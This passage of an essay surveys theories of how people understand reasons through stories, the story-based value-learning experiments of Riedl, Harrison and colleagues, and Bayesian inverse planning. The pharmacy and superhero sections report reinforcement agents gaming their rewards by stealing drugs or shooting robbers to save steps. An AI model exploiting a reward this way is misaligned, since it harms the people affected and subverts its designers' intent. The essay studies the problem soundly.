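5. Stories about people who act for reasons show all of this at work. Little Red Riding Hood wants her grandmother to feel better and thinks a basket of treats will help, so she sets off through the woods. She later runs away because she has recognised the wolf and knows that wolves can hurt people.
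6. Most children hear many such stories, and discuss them with adults who ask why a character did something and correct the answers. This is usually well under way by the age of three or four.
7. Storytelling is therefore the normal way in which children learn to explain people by reasons, and nobody has to assume that they inherit the rules.

Even if every earlier step is true, the last step doesn't strictly follow. Hutto shows that stories would be good teaching material, but children might learn the rules in some other way. He also acknowledges having no precise figures on how many such stories children hear.

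Hutto thinks children learn to understand people's reasons from stories like Red Riding Hood. He therefore has to reject the assumption, shared by the two main rival theories, that children already have the means to understand reasons and can then apply it to such stories. According to theory theory, children interpret people using a theory of how minds work, which they inherit or build up. According to simulation theory, they imagine being in another person's position and see what they would think or do. Hutto can accept that infants attribute goals long before they can follow a story, because understanding someone's reason for acting takes more than knowing what they want.

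Hutto complains that both rival theories take for granted the principles they should explain. A simulation theorist could reply that a child who wants a biscuit and believes it is in the cupboard goes to the cupboard, so belief and desire already work together in the child's own mind. Hutto would probably answer that acting for a reason is different from understanding one. That is true, but a child who can already act for reasons might not need much help from stories to understand them.

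Hutto's own theory has a similar difficulty, since a child may need to understand why Red Riding Hood sets off in order to follow the story. He answers that children begin with picture books that show objects, emotions and actions without reasons. They move gradually to stories with more complicated motives, while adults act out the characters and explain what they are thinking. This avoids the circularity if children can first learn about motives from the adults' explanations or from earlier conversations.

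The evidence so far only partly supports Hutto. *Narratives, culture, and folk psychology* (2016) reports that storytelling practices correlate with cultural differences in when children come to understand false beliefs, but don't seem to play the key role. The paper gives more weight to changes in children's concepts and to learning words for mental states, and favours theory theory on this point. But it prefers Hutto's hypothesis for explaining how people handle the varied and ambiguous cases of everyday life. Hutto can accept the finding about false beliefs because his argument starts from children who already have the concept of belief.

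Hutto allows one exception to the normal route, for some autistic people who have learned explicit rules for working out what others think and feel. His example is Temple Grandin, who has compared herself to an anthropologist on Mars. Such people still report awkwardness, and he takes this as a sign that rules are a poor substitute for early practice with stories. But he also says that their sense of estrangement has deeper roots, so these cases can't show how much of it comes from missing that practice.

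### Strawson's objection

In *Against Narrativity*, Galen Strawson rejects two ideas that often go together: that people typically experience their lives as a story, and that they must do so to live well. Some people, whom he calls Diachronic, naturally feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the future. Others, including Strawson himself, don't, and he calls them Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush up at him, but he has no sense that it happened to the self he is now. He also says he is completely uninterested in what he has made of his life.

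In *‘Against Narrativity’ Reconsidered*, Hyvärinen agrees that many writers have overstated the role of narrative in people's sense of themselves, and recognises himself in Strawson's description of an Episodic person. This objection doesn't undermine Hutto's hypothesis, which is about how people explain particular actions. If John were Episodic, he could still say he left because the hamburger was burnt.

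Strawson's example is a bigger problem for MacIntyre, who held that a life gets its unity from being a quest for the good, as Mela explains in *Life's journeys* (2024). Strawson seems to manage without a quest. MacIntyre's defenders could say that Strawson's life has a narrative shape whether or not he looks for it. Strawson replies that every life would then have a narrative shape, including the lives of dogs and horses, which can also be the subjects of excellent biographies.

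He sees the same problem in the suggestion that making coffee is a narrative because it takes thinking ahead and doing things in the right order. In that sense, he says, the claim is trivial. This is a serious problem for the weaker reading of MacIntyre's bus-stop example, but less of one for Hutto, because his claim about how children learn could turn out to be false.

Strawson raises another difficulty that does affect Hutto. Hutto thinks that outsiders often guess people's reasons wrongly and that the best way to find out why someone acted is to ask them. Strawson points out that people often revise their own stories without knowing it. When John Dean testified at the Watergate hearings about his conversations with President Nixon, he was largely right about each person's position but often wrong about what they had said, as the tapes later proved. Strawson sees no reason to think Dean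 was protecting his pride. He doesn't think such revision is inevitable, so asking people is still sensible, but their answers need checking.

### Velleman's objection

Velleman (2003), in *Narrative Explanation*, asked whether a story explains anything beyond the causes it mentions. In his main example, taken from Aristotle, a man murders Mitys, and later a statue of Mitys falls on the murderer and kills him. This makes a good story even if the fall was an accident. By contrast, "Aristarchus proposed that the earth goes round the sun, and centuries later Copernicus proposed it again" hardly seems like a story. Neither pair of events has a causal link. Velleman concluded that the difference lies in the audience, because the murderer's death satisfies their indignation at the murder.

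Velleman thought that every story takes its audience through a sequence of feelings that reaches a resolution. Fear can begin the sequence because it makes people act and so leads to something else, and grief can end it because it responds to a loss that nobody can undo. By the end, listeners know how they feel about the events, and they may mistake this for knowing why the events happened. Velleman considered this mistake especially dangerous in court, where jurors may believe the lawyer with the more satisfying story.

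He also found a gap in Schank's later theory, in which people understand a new event by matching it to a story they remember. Someone who remembers that a duke died and then a duchess died can match that story to the news that a king died and then a queen died, and still not know why the queen died.

A story can even succeed without giving the reason for a character's behavior. Velleman discusses Herodotus's tale of Psammenitus, a defeated Egyptian king who stands unmoved while his captors lead his daughter past as a servant and his son past on the way to execution. Then he sees an old servant among the prisoners and breaks down. Montaigne thought the king was already so full of grief that a little more was too much for him. The critic Walter Benjamin suggested, among other things, that the king couldn't weep for his children because their fate was his own. Readers have enjoyed the story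 for thousands of years without knowing which explanation is right, so their enjoyment is no evidence that they understand the king.

A defender of narrative can reply that Velleman has described only a risk that audiences will confuse satisfaction with explanation. He grants that they can avoid this confusion, and that a plot without any causes would be absurd. Red Riding Hood's reasons for setting out explain her journey whether or not the ending satisfies anyone.

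This reply, however, suggests that a story may be unnecessary. If her reasons explain what she did, someone could list her beliefs and desires without telling a story, as PAM listed a robber's goals and plans. A reviewer of Hutto's book *Folk Psychological Narratives* separates its claim that children acquire folk psychology through stories from its claim that folk psychology is itself a kind of storytelling. Velleman's argument is mainly a problem for the second claim. Children might need stories to learn which facts about a person are relevant, and later be able to use that knowledge without stories.

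### What would follow for a machine

The strongest version of the claim is that people need stories to learn to explain one another's actions by reasons. If so, a machine would need them as much as a child does. Hutto's own version is weaker, since he accepts that some people learn a workable substitute from explicit rules. He also gives a reason to think a machine could learn from stories. Simple neural networks can learn grammatical patterns from examples, and he considers the pattern linking beliefs, desires and actions simpler than even basic grammar.

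But Hutto doesn't claim that stories are sufficient, even for children. A child comes to them already knowing something about what people want, responds emotionally to the characters, and has an adult nearby to object when an explanation makes no sense. A machine with only the stories might learn that people act on their beliefs and desires but still attribute the wrong ones to John, so it would often do better to ask him.

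## The case for teaching human values through stories

Hutto thought that children learn from stories how reasons work. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted machines to learn how to behave from stories. In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), they suggested that a system able to read and understand stories could learn a culture's unstated values.

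### No user manual

Riedl and Harrison start from the same difficulty as John's hamburger order, which is that nobody can list everything a machine should avoid. Riedl told Vice that AI would harm people because it doesn't understand what harm is, not out of malice. He and Harrison concluded that machines would have to learn values.

In *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016), Riedl proposed that computers learn human values from the collected fiction of different cultures, since humanity has no user manual to scan into them. Some of these stories are meant to teach, like the tale of George Washington admitting that he chopped down a cherry tree. Riedl thought that fiction meant only to entertain could teach values too, because its heroes act on the values of their culture, whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world. Authors seldom state these values and may not notice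 that they are following them. For example, a writer might have a character wait his turn at the pharmacy without mentioning that queueing is fair.

Stories also have practical advantages over demonstrations, in which a person shows a machine how to do a task. People can tell a story without knowing anything about the machine or its surroundings, and they can report what a character is thinking, which an onlooker can't see. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues pointed out in *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) that it is also hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. A story can show what not to do by including a character who does the wrong thing.

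Riedl and Harrison tested a more modest version of this proposal. In *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, a report by the radio station WABE, Riedl said that novels and films were still too complicated for AI to understand, so his group asked people to tell machines very simple stories, more like explanations. The experiments tested what a machine can learn from a few sentences about buying medicine, so they don't show what it could learn from literature.

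### From stories to a plot graph

*Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2012) describes how a program called Scheherazade used the simple stories to learn a script of the kind that Schank's group had written by hand.

The researchers began by paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, about 60 cents each to describe a situation such as eating at a fast-food restaurant. Each sentence had to describe one event with one verb, and writers had to use the characters' names instead of pronouns, which let the program avoid most of the difficulties of ordinary English. One story began with John driving to the restaurant, standing in line and ordering food.

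Scheherazade then grouped sentences that described the same event. It compared their grammar and the meanings of their words, so "John orders food" and "Mary orders a burger" could go together. It also compared where each sentence came in the story, to separate similar events such as waiting in line at a cinema for tickets and later for popcorn. Each group became an event, and the program discarded sentences that fit no group.

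To work out the order of two events, the program counted the stories that included both. If *n* stories did so and *k* of them put ordering before paying, its confidence that ordering comes first was

confidence = [C(*n*, 1) + C(*n*, 2) + … + C(*n*, *k*)] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* stories from *n*. If eight stories out of ten put ordering first, the confidence is 0.99. An even split gives 0.62, which falls short of the threshold of about 0.7 that the researchers recommended. A majority of six to four gives 0.83 and passes, although that is weak evidence that one event *has* to precede the other. A second procedure restored some rejected links where the stories usually put more events between two points than the script did.

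The program also needed to identify which events rule each other out. The 2012 version didn't do this, so its restaurant script included both collecting food at a drive-through window and sitting down inside. Li and colleagues proposed detecting such pairs by how rarely both events occur in the same story, and a later version marked exclusions as well as optional events. The result is a plot graph, a network of the events that can occur in a kind of story, with links showing which must come before others and which exclude each other. The group first used these graphs for entertainment. In *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl used them to build stories in which a user plays one of the characters.

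Scheherazade needed surprisingly few stories. From 30 accounts of fast-food restaurants, it formed groups in which about 84% of the sentences belonged together. For 68 accounts of a date at the cinema, which used more varied language, the figure was 72%. Li and colleagues then corrected the cinema groups by hand, had the program order the events, and asked other workers to check the result. Where the program put one event directly before another, the workers agreed with it 70% of the time, and whenever they were unanimous, they agreed with the program. Where it left the order open, they agreed only 28% of the time, partly because the researchers had asked which order was more *likely*.

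### The pharmacy errand

Riedl and Harrison's program Quixote converts a plot graph into a reward signal, a number that a learning system receives after each action and learns to increase. As Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl explain in *Learning from Stories*, Quixote arranges all the acceptable stories in a branching tree, where two stories share a path until they differ. The agent earns a reward when it carries out the next event on some branch, and then moves along that branch. Without the tree, it could collect rewards forever by walking in and out of the pharmacy, since the stories include entering and leaving buildings.

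In the main experiment, the agent earned 10 points for an event, multiplied by the share of stories that included it, and lost 1 point for anything else. Common events therefore earned more than rare ones, whatever their moral importance. If one storyteller in ten mentioned letting a sick customer go first, the agent would earn only 1 point for doing so.

The agent operated in Pharmacy World, a simulated town with a house, a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. Its task was to bring medicine home. Strong drugs were better than weak ones but required a prescription as well as money, and a quarter of medical examinations did not lead to a prescription.

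Suppose the agent gets a reward only for arriving home with medicine. To buy the strong drugs, it must visit the clinic and the bank, then ask for the drugs and pay. Taking them without paying gets the same result in fewer steps. An agent that learns to take the fewest steps will therefore steal the drugs and still receive the full reward.

Quixote gives the agent points for getting examined, withdrawing money and paying for the drugs, and an agent that steals the drugs misses out on those points. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drugs and took them home. If the clinic couldn't give it a prescription, it tried the doctor's office after visiting the bank. If that failed too, it got the weak drugs instead.

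The researchers made this test easy by writing the 213 stories themselves and matching the events to the agent's actions by hand, so they tested the reward method but not the ability to learn from other people's writing. They also asked 83 people to watch pairs of agents and say which seemed more humanlike. In 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for bringing medicine home, people chose Quixote's agent 74 times and the other 20 times, with 14 ties. They preferred an agent copied from human players to Quixote's by 42 to 14, with 35 ties. The human players kept looking for a prescription until they had tried everywhere, while Quixote's agent made a stop at the bank in between. These results are encouraging, but because many people steal, an agent that seems humanlike may still behave badly.

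A harder test removed single events from the stories. The agent usually still behaved acceptably, but it went back to stealing when the missing event was withdrawing money or buying either drug. It no longer earned points for paying, so the extra steps only lowered its score. It could also steal if the program matched "buy strong drugs" to two actions, purchasing them and merely picking them up.

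Riedl recognised this limit in a comment reproduced in a forum post, *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, where he said that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" and "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating the stories. The agent did not model the pharmacist's wish to be paid. John's hamburger would pose a different problem, because an agent trained on ordinary restaurant stories would earn points for eating the burnt meat and paying the bill.

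### Goofus and Gallant

For their next project, the researchers looked for stories that already indicated who was behaving well. *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, shows two boys in the same everyday situations, in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does.

Frazier and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They used half the sentences to train several programs to distinguish normative behavior, which conforms to a society's expectations, from behavior that violates them. The most accurate program, a version of the early language model BERT, classified 90.8% of the remaining sentences correctly, compared with 61.4% before this training. Twenty people who tried the task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time.

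To find out whether the programs had learned about behavior in general or only about this comic, the researchers tested them on events from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots for writers, and on fans' summaries of science fiction. The table also includes XLNet, another language model, and a baseline showing how well a program would do by always choosing the more common label. The baseline can be calculated from the precision and recall that Frazier and colleagues published.

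| Test material | Always choosing the more common label | BERT, trained only on the comic | XLNet, trained only on the comic | Best result after more training on the test's own kind of story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | 51% | 90.8% | 84.6% | Not applicable |
| *Plotto* | 74% | 74.1% | 54.3% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | 63% | 65.0% | 73.1% | 87.4% |

BERT was no more accurate on *Plotto* than a program that always guessed the more common label, although it did find about half of the events with the rarer label, which such a program would have missed. XLNet did better on science fiction but much worse on *Plotto*, so a designer who had to choose one program in advance couldn't have relied on either. Adding a modest number of new labels helped a great deal, but part of the project's appeal had been that it wouldn't need them.

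It is also somewhat unclear what the labels mean. Frazier and colleagues asked people judging the *Plotto* events to consider whether the behavior would be surprising in context, which is different from whether it is right or wrong. If a man desperate for money forges a friend's name on a loan, that may be wrong but not very surprising, and saving a stranger from a fire may be both surprising and admirable.

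### Using the comic to guide an agent

A classifier that recognizes good manners does not by itself affect what an agent does. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) tried to use the comic-trained classifier to guide an agent's behavior. The classifier served as a "prior", giving the agent a bias toward acceptable behavior before it had learned anything about its task. They gave 83% and 85% as the classifier's earlier accuracy on new stories without retraining, but those figures are closer to the results *with* retraining.

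The researchers compared several ways to use the classifier, which gives an action one score for being acceptable (L⁺) and another for being unacceptable (L⁻). The simplest method multiplies the task reward by L⁺. Another method, policy shaping, leaves the reward alone and multiplies the agent's preference for each available action by L⁺ − L⁻ before the agent chooses.

The agents then played three text games. In one, a superhero had to stop a bank robbery and could save time by beating an informant and shooting the robbers. An agent trained only on the task reward learned to do this. Agents that combined the classifier's score with their reward almost always took the longer route, which included doing the informant a favor and persuading the robbers to surrender. The policy-shaping agent also favored that route, but less consistently.

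In another game, a post office clerk earned points for stamping forms and gave up some of those points by stopping to help people. The reward-multiplying agents hardly ever helped, because helping earned no task reward and multiplying zero by a high score still gives zero. The policy-shaping agent helped much more often, but earned only about 40% of the highest task score. Designers can adjust this balance by changing the weight of the classifier's score, but the comic doesn't show how many points an agent should give up to help someone.

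The classifier itself was not very reliable. It gave "annoy teammates" an average of 0.345 for acceptability and 0.218 for unacceptability, close to the 0.363 and 0.200 it gave "help teammates". It rated "go north" as slightly unacceptable. Its scores also depended on wording. One of three sets of descriptions for the same superhero actions led the agent to mix good behavior with bad.

Another problem is how the researchers measured good behavior. Outside the superhero game, they counted any action as normative if it was off the shortest route and didn't make the task fail. Taken literally, this would include annoying a teammate, so two agents' scores of roughly 40% for normative actions in a game about a sports team may overstate how well they behaved.

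### Which principle?

An agent that learns only that Goofus is wrong may not be able to identify what to avoid next time. For a follow-up paper, *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues asked people to name the principle that each comic upheld or violated. They sorted the answers for 772 comics into 13 principles, including patience, cleanliness and respect, and trained a program to predict them.

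The program chose the right principle 32% of the time from descriptions of the comics, and 27% when it also had the picture. Always answering "friendliness" would have scored 17%. People averaged 14%, but they had no training and judged only 13 of the comics, so the comparison is unfair to them. People had found it fairly easy to say whether behavior in the comic was acceptable, but they found it much harder to agree on why. A boy who helps his sister tidy her room could be an example of friendliness, cooperation or assistiveness, which were separate principles on the list.

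### What came next

These projects now belong mainly to the history of value alignment. Riedl's group developed the original idea further in *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023). Their agent builds one network of facts from an example story and another from its own surroundings, then rewards itself for making the second resemble the first. It can learn from the state of the story's world as well as a sequence of events, but it still needs a good example to imitate.

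Other researchers infer people's values from their choices and actions, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*. Language models have also made small classifiers like those trained on *Goofus & Gallant* largely unnecessary. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text, including stories, and then usually on people's judgements of the models' answers. A general model can assess whether an action is rude without first being trained on the comic.

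The premise behind the earlier work still matters because people still write the text that machines learn from. A story can be evidence of what people usually do, what they approve of, or what a particular person wants. Quixote learned what people usually do, and the comic's classifier learned something about what they approve of. Neither learned what the patient waiting at home wanted, and someone in severe pain might well prefer a robot that politely asks to go to the front of the queue.

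### Villains and unreliable heroes

Many stories include characters whom nobody should copy. Riedl and Harrison addressed this problem through the way they rewarded their system, Quixote. According to Georgia Tech's press release *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Quixote earns rewards for acting like the protagonist, but not for acting like the antagonist or at random.

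This works for buying medicine but not for PAM's liquor-store story, in which the protagonist is the robber. Scheherazade also learned a plot graph for a bank robbery, in which John collects the money and drives away, and Sally cries and presses the alarm. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) later trained Quixote agents in a simulated robbery, using stories from Mechanical Turk workers. People can agree about how robberies usually go, just as they can about how to buy medicine, and an agent playing the robber could commit a crime by following such stories.

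Labelled characters avoid this problem because the editors of *Highlights* have already decided that Gallant is right. But the moral judgement then comes from the labels, much as THUNDER's came from Reeves. Without labels, readers recognise a villain partly because they already disapprove of what he does. They can also judge by how other characters react and how the story ends, but these clues can mislead, since a story may reward a charming thief.

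A commenter on the forum post proposed teaching machines in the order that parents teach children, with simple tales of good and evil first and troubling stories later. This might help a machine learn enough to recognise an unreliable hero, though nobody in the discussion had tested it. Riedl named Quixote after Cervantes's character, who read chivalric romances, decided to live as a knight, and fared badly.

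### What storytellers leave out

Riedl admitted that because storytellers skip what everyone knows, the most ordinary facts about a situation could be the hardest to learn. A news report about a bank robbery covers what made it newsworthy, so a machine might never learn what bank robberies have in common. His solution was to pay people to write about typical events in as much detail as the machine needed. He also pointed to children's books that explain what adults take for granted about situations such as a visit to the doctor.

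Stories written to order include steps that most novelists would omit, such as standing in line. But Li's writers started and stopped at different points, which left the program with little evidence about how the situations begin and end. And nobody describing a trip to the pharmacy would mention that they didn't push another customer over. Quixote discourages such behavior by taking away a point for actions outside the stories, but if pushing someone over saved five steps, losing one point would be a weak deterrent.

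### Trouble makes better stories

An uneventful trip to the pharmacy is hardly worth telling anyone about. Riedl went further and said that all stories interesting enough to tell are in some sense outliers. People also tend to remember the unusual. He thought a reader could sometimes infer the normal case from the exception. For example, if a storyteller is surprised that a waiter brought the food at once, waiters are probably slower usually. When the reader can't infer the normal case, he again suggested asking people for typical stories.

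That remedy is not much help with the enormous collections of text used to train language models. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), suggested that models inherit biases from the stories in their training data, but found that researchers had barely investigated the effect. A few months later, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) described some of the narrative content in such data in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*. They trained a program to score 13 million short passages from Dolma, an open collection of more than three trillion tokens (words and parts of words).

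The average passage in the collection scored close to the minimum on a scale from 1 to 5 for conflict, for characters' emotions, and for their thoughts and motives. Conflict was more prominent in posts from the discussion site Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, which also presented more events from a character's point of view. An AI system that learned what people think and want from these sources would therefore also be exposed to an unusual amount of conflict. Developers couldn't correct this just by adding or removing whole sources, because passages from the same source varied almost as much as passages in the entire collection.

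Johnson and colleagues deliberately included extra narrative passages, so the true averages for the whole collection are probably even lower. Each passage was only three sentences long, which left little room for a motive to appear. The researchers also didn't test whether any of these features affects how a model behaves, so the risk of a bias toward conflict is reasonable to suspect but untested.

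### Whose stories?

A culture's stories pass on its prejudices along with its manners. Before using *Plotto*, Frazier and colleagues removed its racist and misogynistic plots, which reduced the collection from 1,462 to 900. They chose what to remove using values they had not learned from the book. They also left out older *Goofus & Gallant* strips because ideas about proper behavior had changed over the decades, and acknowledged that the strip teaches American values.

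They replied that developers could retrain the program on labelled stories from other cultures. This would work well for a robot that has to follow the customs of one town, if someone can find the stories, but Al Nahian and colleagues admitted in 2021 that such collections are uncommon. Combining stories from many cultures would show a machine where the cultures agree, and it might learn to be careful where they don't. It would still face the difficulty Genesis had with the cyberattacks on Estonia, because it could see both sides and still have no way to choose between them.

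### Learning to drive

Wu and Lin (2017) objected in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* that stories may not contain enough detail for complicated skills such as driving. Quixote partly addresses this. Its agent learned to get around town by trial and error and used stories only to learn which events mattered, so the stories didn't have to specify every movement. A car could similarly practise steering in a simulator and learn from stories to stop for an injured person.

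But being considerate often depends on exactly how someone does something. A driver has to judge distance and speed to pass a nervous cyclist safely, and a story in which the driver leaves "plenty of room" doesn't specify either.

Wu and Lin proposed learning from large amounts of ordinary human behavior instead, assuming that most of it is ethical. Their method penalizes an agent for doing things people almost never do in the same situation and rewards it for doing things they nearly always do. In a driving simulation, their agent hit far fewer injured cats without causing noticeably more collisions. However, the "human" behavior came from a program that followed ethical rules the researchers had chosen. Recordings of real drivers would contain the detail that stories lack, but a car trained on them would also learn to speed on many roads.

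## The case for inferring goals by modelling people as planners

Inverse planning works backwards from people's actions to the goal that would explain them. A self-driving car that copied human drivers would learn to speed, but one that used inverse planning might infer that they speed because they want to arrive sooner.

Advocates of modelling people as planners think we all infer goals this way whenever we watch someone act, because we expect others to choose reasonable means to their ends. On this view, nobody needs a script to understand why John went to a restaurant, since anyone who was hungry and had money would have good reason to go in, sit down and order. The restaurant script is then a by-product of planning, a list of what sensible customers do when they face the same situation many times. Stories are by-products too, since they record how particular people planned and what went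 wrong.

Wilensky's PAM also reasoned backwards from a gun to a robbery, but it relied on knowledge of which plans serve which goals. An inverse planner works out the plans itself and estimates how probable each explanation is.

### From actions to a probable goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, expressed the idea with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

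The left side is the probability that a person has a certain goal, given what they did and where they did it. The first factor on the right is how probable those actions would be if the person had that goal. The second, the prior, is how probable the goal was before anyone saw the actions. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". An observer multiplies the two factors for each possible goal, then scales the results so they add to 1.

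The first factor comes from a planner, a procedure that works out how much each available action would cost on the way to a goal. For someone crossing a room, the cost might just be the distance left to walk. People don't always take the best route, so the model makes better actions more probable without making them certain:

P(action | goal, situation) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Here exp is the exponential function, and an action's value is the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal by taking that action. β represents how consistently the person chooses well. An action that saves two steps is about 55 times as probable as the alternative if β is 2, but less than three times as probable if β is 0.5.

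### John's bill

Suppose John could have only two goals, to have a decent meal or to eat without paying. The numbers below are invented.

| What John does | Possible goal | Prior | Probability of the actions, given the goal | Product | Probability of the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a burnt meal uneaten and unpaid | Have a decent meal | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.997 |
| | Eat without paying | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
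| Eats a good meal and leaves without paying | Have a decent meal | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.00475 | 0.11 |
| | Eat without paying | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

John doesn't pay in either case, but the observer draws opposite conclusions. Someone who came for a free meal would probably have eaten at least some of the burnt one. The figure of 0.3 is fairly low because many customers would have asked for another hamburger, but this hardly affects the conclusion because the same behavior is 15 times less probable for a cheat.

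The priors have to come from somewhere else. A restaurant script could supply them, because it specifies that customers normally arrive hungry and with money. A story could change them, for instance if John had been thrown out of three other restaurants that week.

### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. They showed volunteers animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and told them the dot was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people saw three possible destinations, marked A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each one.

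The researchers compared these ratings with four models. They illustrated the differences between the models with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards the same destination she had all along, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand such as posting a letter. Three of the models correspond to these explanations. The fourth does no planning and assumes that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards.

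In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make one or more journeys and then predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new route |
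|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest direction only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best planning model matched people closely in every experiment. But in the first, the simple rule about direction did almost as well, so the high correlation alone is weak evidence that people reason about plans.

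The better evidence comes from the few animations where the models disagreed. In some of these, the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it, then took a step that would have suited either A or B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien going to B would have used the gap. The rule about direction didn't take the gap into account, so it gave A and B about the same rating. To get this right, an observer has to consider what the alien *would* have done with a different goal, which isn't in any list of its actions.

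The model that best matched people's answers varied between experiments, but in each one it was also the model that best explained the aliens' movements. Baker and colleagues took this to mean that people may have been choosing the kind of goal that suited what they saw. This is a reasonable reply to the concern that they could always find a model to fit.

The mazes left out most of what makes people hard to understand. Everyone knew that the alien had a goal, and the first two experiments marked its possible destinations. The models also assumed that the alien could see the whole maze, so they couldn't represent someone like Maxi, who looks in the wrong place because he doesn't know that someone has moved what he wants. Baker and colleagues sketched how the same mathematics could describe a head chef dividing cooks, burners and ingredients among several dishes, but they didn't build that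 model.

### What an action costs

A goal alone doesn't explain why someone pursues it today and gives it up tomorrow. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, proposed that people, including young children, expect others to weigh rewards against costs. In the simplest case, the utility of a plan is

utility = reward of the outcome − total cost of the actions

and a person is more likely to choose a plan with higher utility. An observer can apply Bayes' rule to work backwards from a choice to the rewards and costs that probably produced it.

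This predicts that an observer can learn more from an action when it takes more effort. If John crosses the city for a hamburger, he must want it a lot, whereas he might cross the street for one even if he wanted it only a little. An observer can learn more from a refusal when the task is easy. A waiter who won't fetch ketchup from the next table evidently doesn't care much about his customer, but one who won't drive to a shop for it may care a great deal.

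In one experiment by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, five-year-olds watched a puppet take crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, and cookies when the cookies were closer. He had chosen each snack once, but the children concluded that he preferred crackers. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers better than cookies and a second liked both equally. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took cookies. Neither puppet had tried to climb, and the one who liked both snacks equally had no reason to. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one who preferred crackers.

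Even two-year-olds took effort into account when they judged character. They saw one puppet make a toy play music at the first attempt and another succeed only after several. Both puppets then refused to help the child's parent with the toy. The children preferred to play with the more competent puppet, but they judged the less competent one nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for him.

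These results are difficult to explain with scripts. No routine for choosing snacks includes the rule that someone who prefers crackers but takes a cookie probably can't climb, and the children seem unlikely to have learned such a rule. The results do fit the idea that children combine a few general expectations about how difficult and how rewarding actions are.

The same approach can cover goals that involve other people. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) proposed a model that infers whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues explain such goals by letting one person's rewards depend on another's. A waiter who hurries back with a fresh hamburger may want John to enjoy his dinner, and he may also want a tip. An observer could separate the two motives by watching how he treats customers who never tip.

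### Who lists the goals?

Bayes' rule can only compare goals that have already been proposed. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that an infinite number of goals could explain any behavior, and that a sufficiently complicated goal can fit a path arbitrarily closely. A man who wanders a little on his way home might have a separate reason for every turn. Their model gives complicated goals lower priors, so it infers an extra stop only when there is good evidence for one. If the man passes through the same corner shop whether he starts from his office or his doctor's, he probably means to go there.

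That is a sensible way to choose between explanations, but it doesn't help much when the right one is missing. Suppose John leaves a perfectly good hamburger uneaten and unpaid for. The probability of his doing this might be 0.001 if he wanted a decent meal and 0.0005 if he wanted a free one. With the earlier priors, the formula gives a 97% probability that he wanted a decent meal, although neither goal explains what he did. He may have had a call from the hospital about his daughter. A program could detect that both probabilities were tiny and infer that an explanation was missing, but the formula wouldn't generate the one about his daughter.

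Scripts and stories are good sources of possible goals. Schank and Abelson's themes would suggest that a diner might be an inspector, and novels contain many reasons for leaving a restaurant in a hurry. A language model trained on a lot of this writing could propose goals, and a planner could then test which ones fit John's actions.

Costs raise a similar difficulty, though the invented numbers make it easy to miss. Someone who wanted a decent meal had only a 0.005 probability of eating a good one and leaving without paying. But that is the cheapest way to get a decent meal, just as stealing the drugs was the quickest way for Quixote's agent to bring medicine home. The planner will give the right answer only if it already counts theft as costly. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues concentrated on cases with obvious physical costs and set aside those that involve cultural norms. They also said it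 isn't clear how anyone could put a cost on breaking a social norm without knowing what the norm is. The restaurant script includes the norm of paying, since its customers pay before they leave.

### Mistakes that repeat

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people think of others as planners. Because this is a theory of how people *think* others act, they argue, it could be correct even though people are often irrational. They compare this way of thinking to the everyday understanding of physics, which is too simple but useful for catching a ball.

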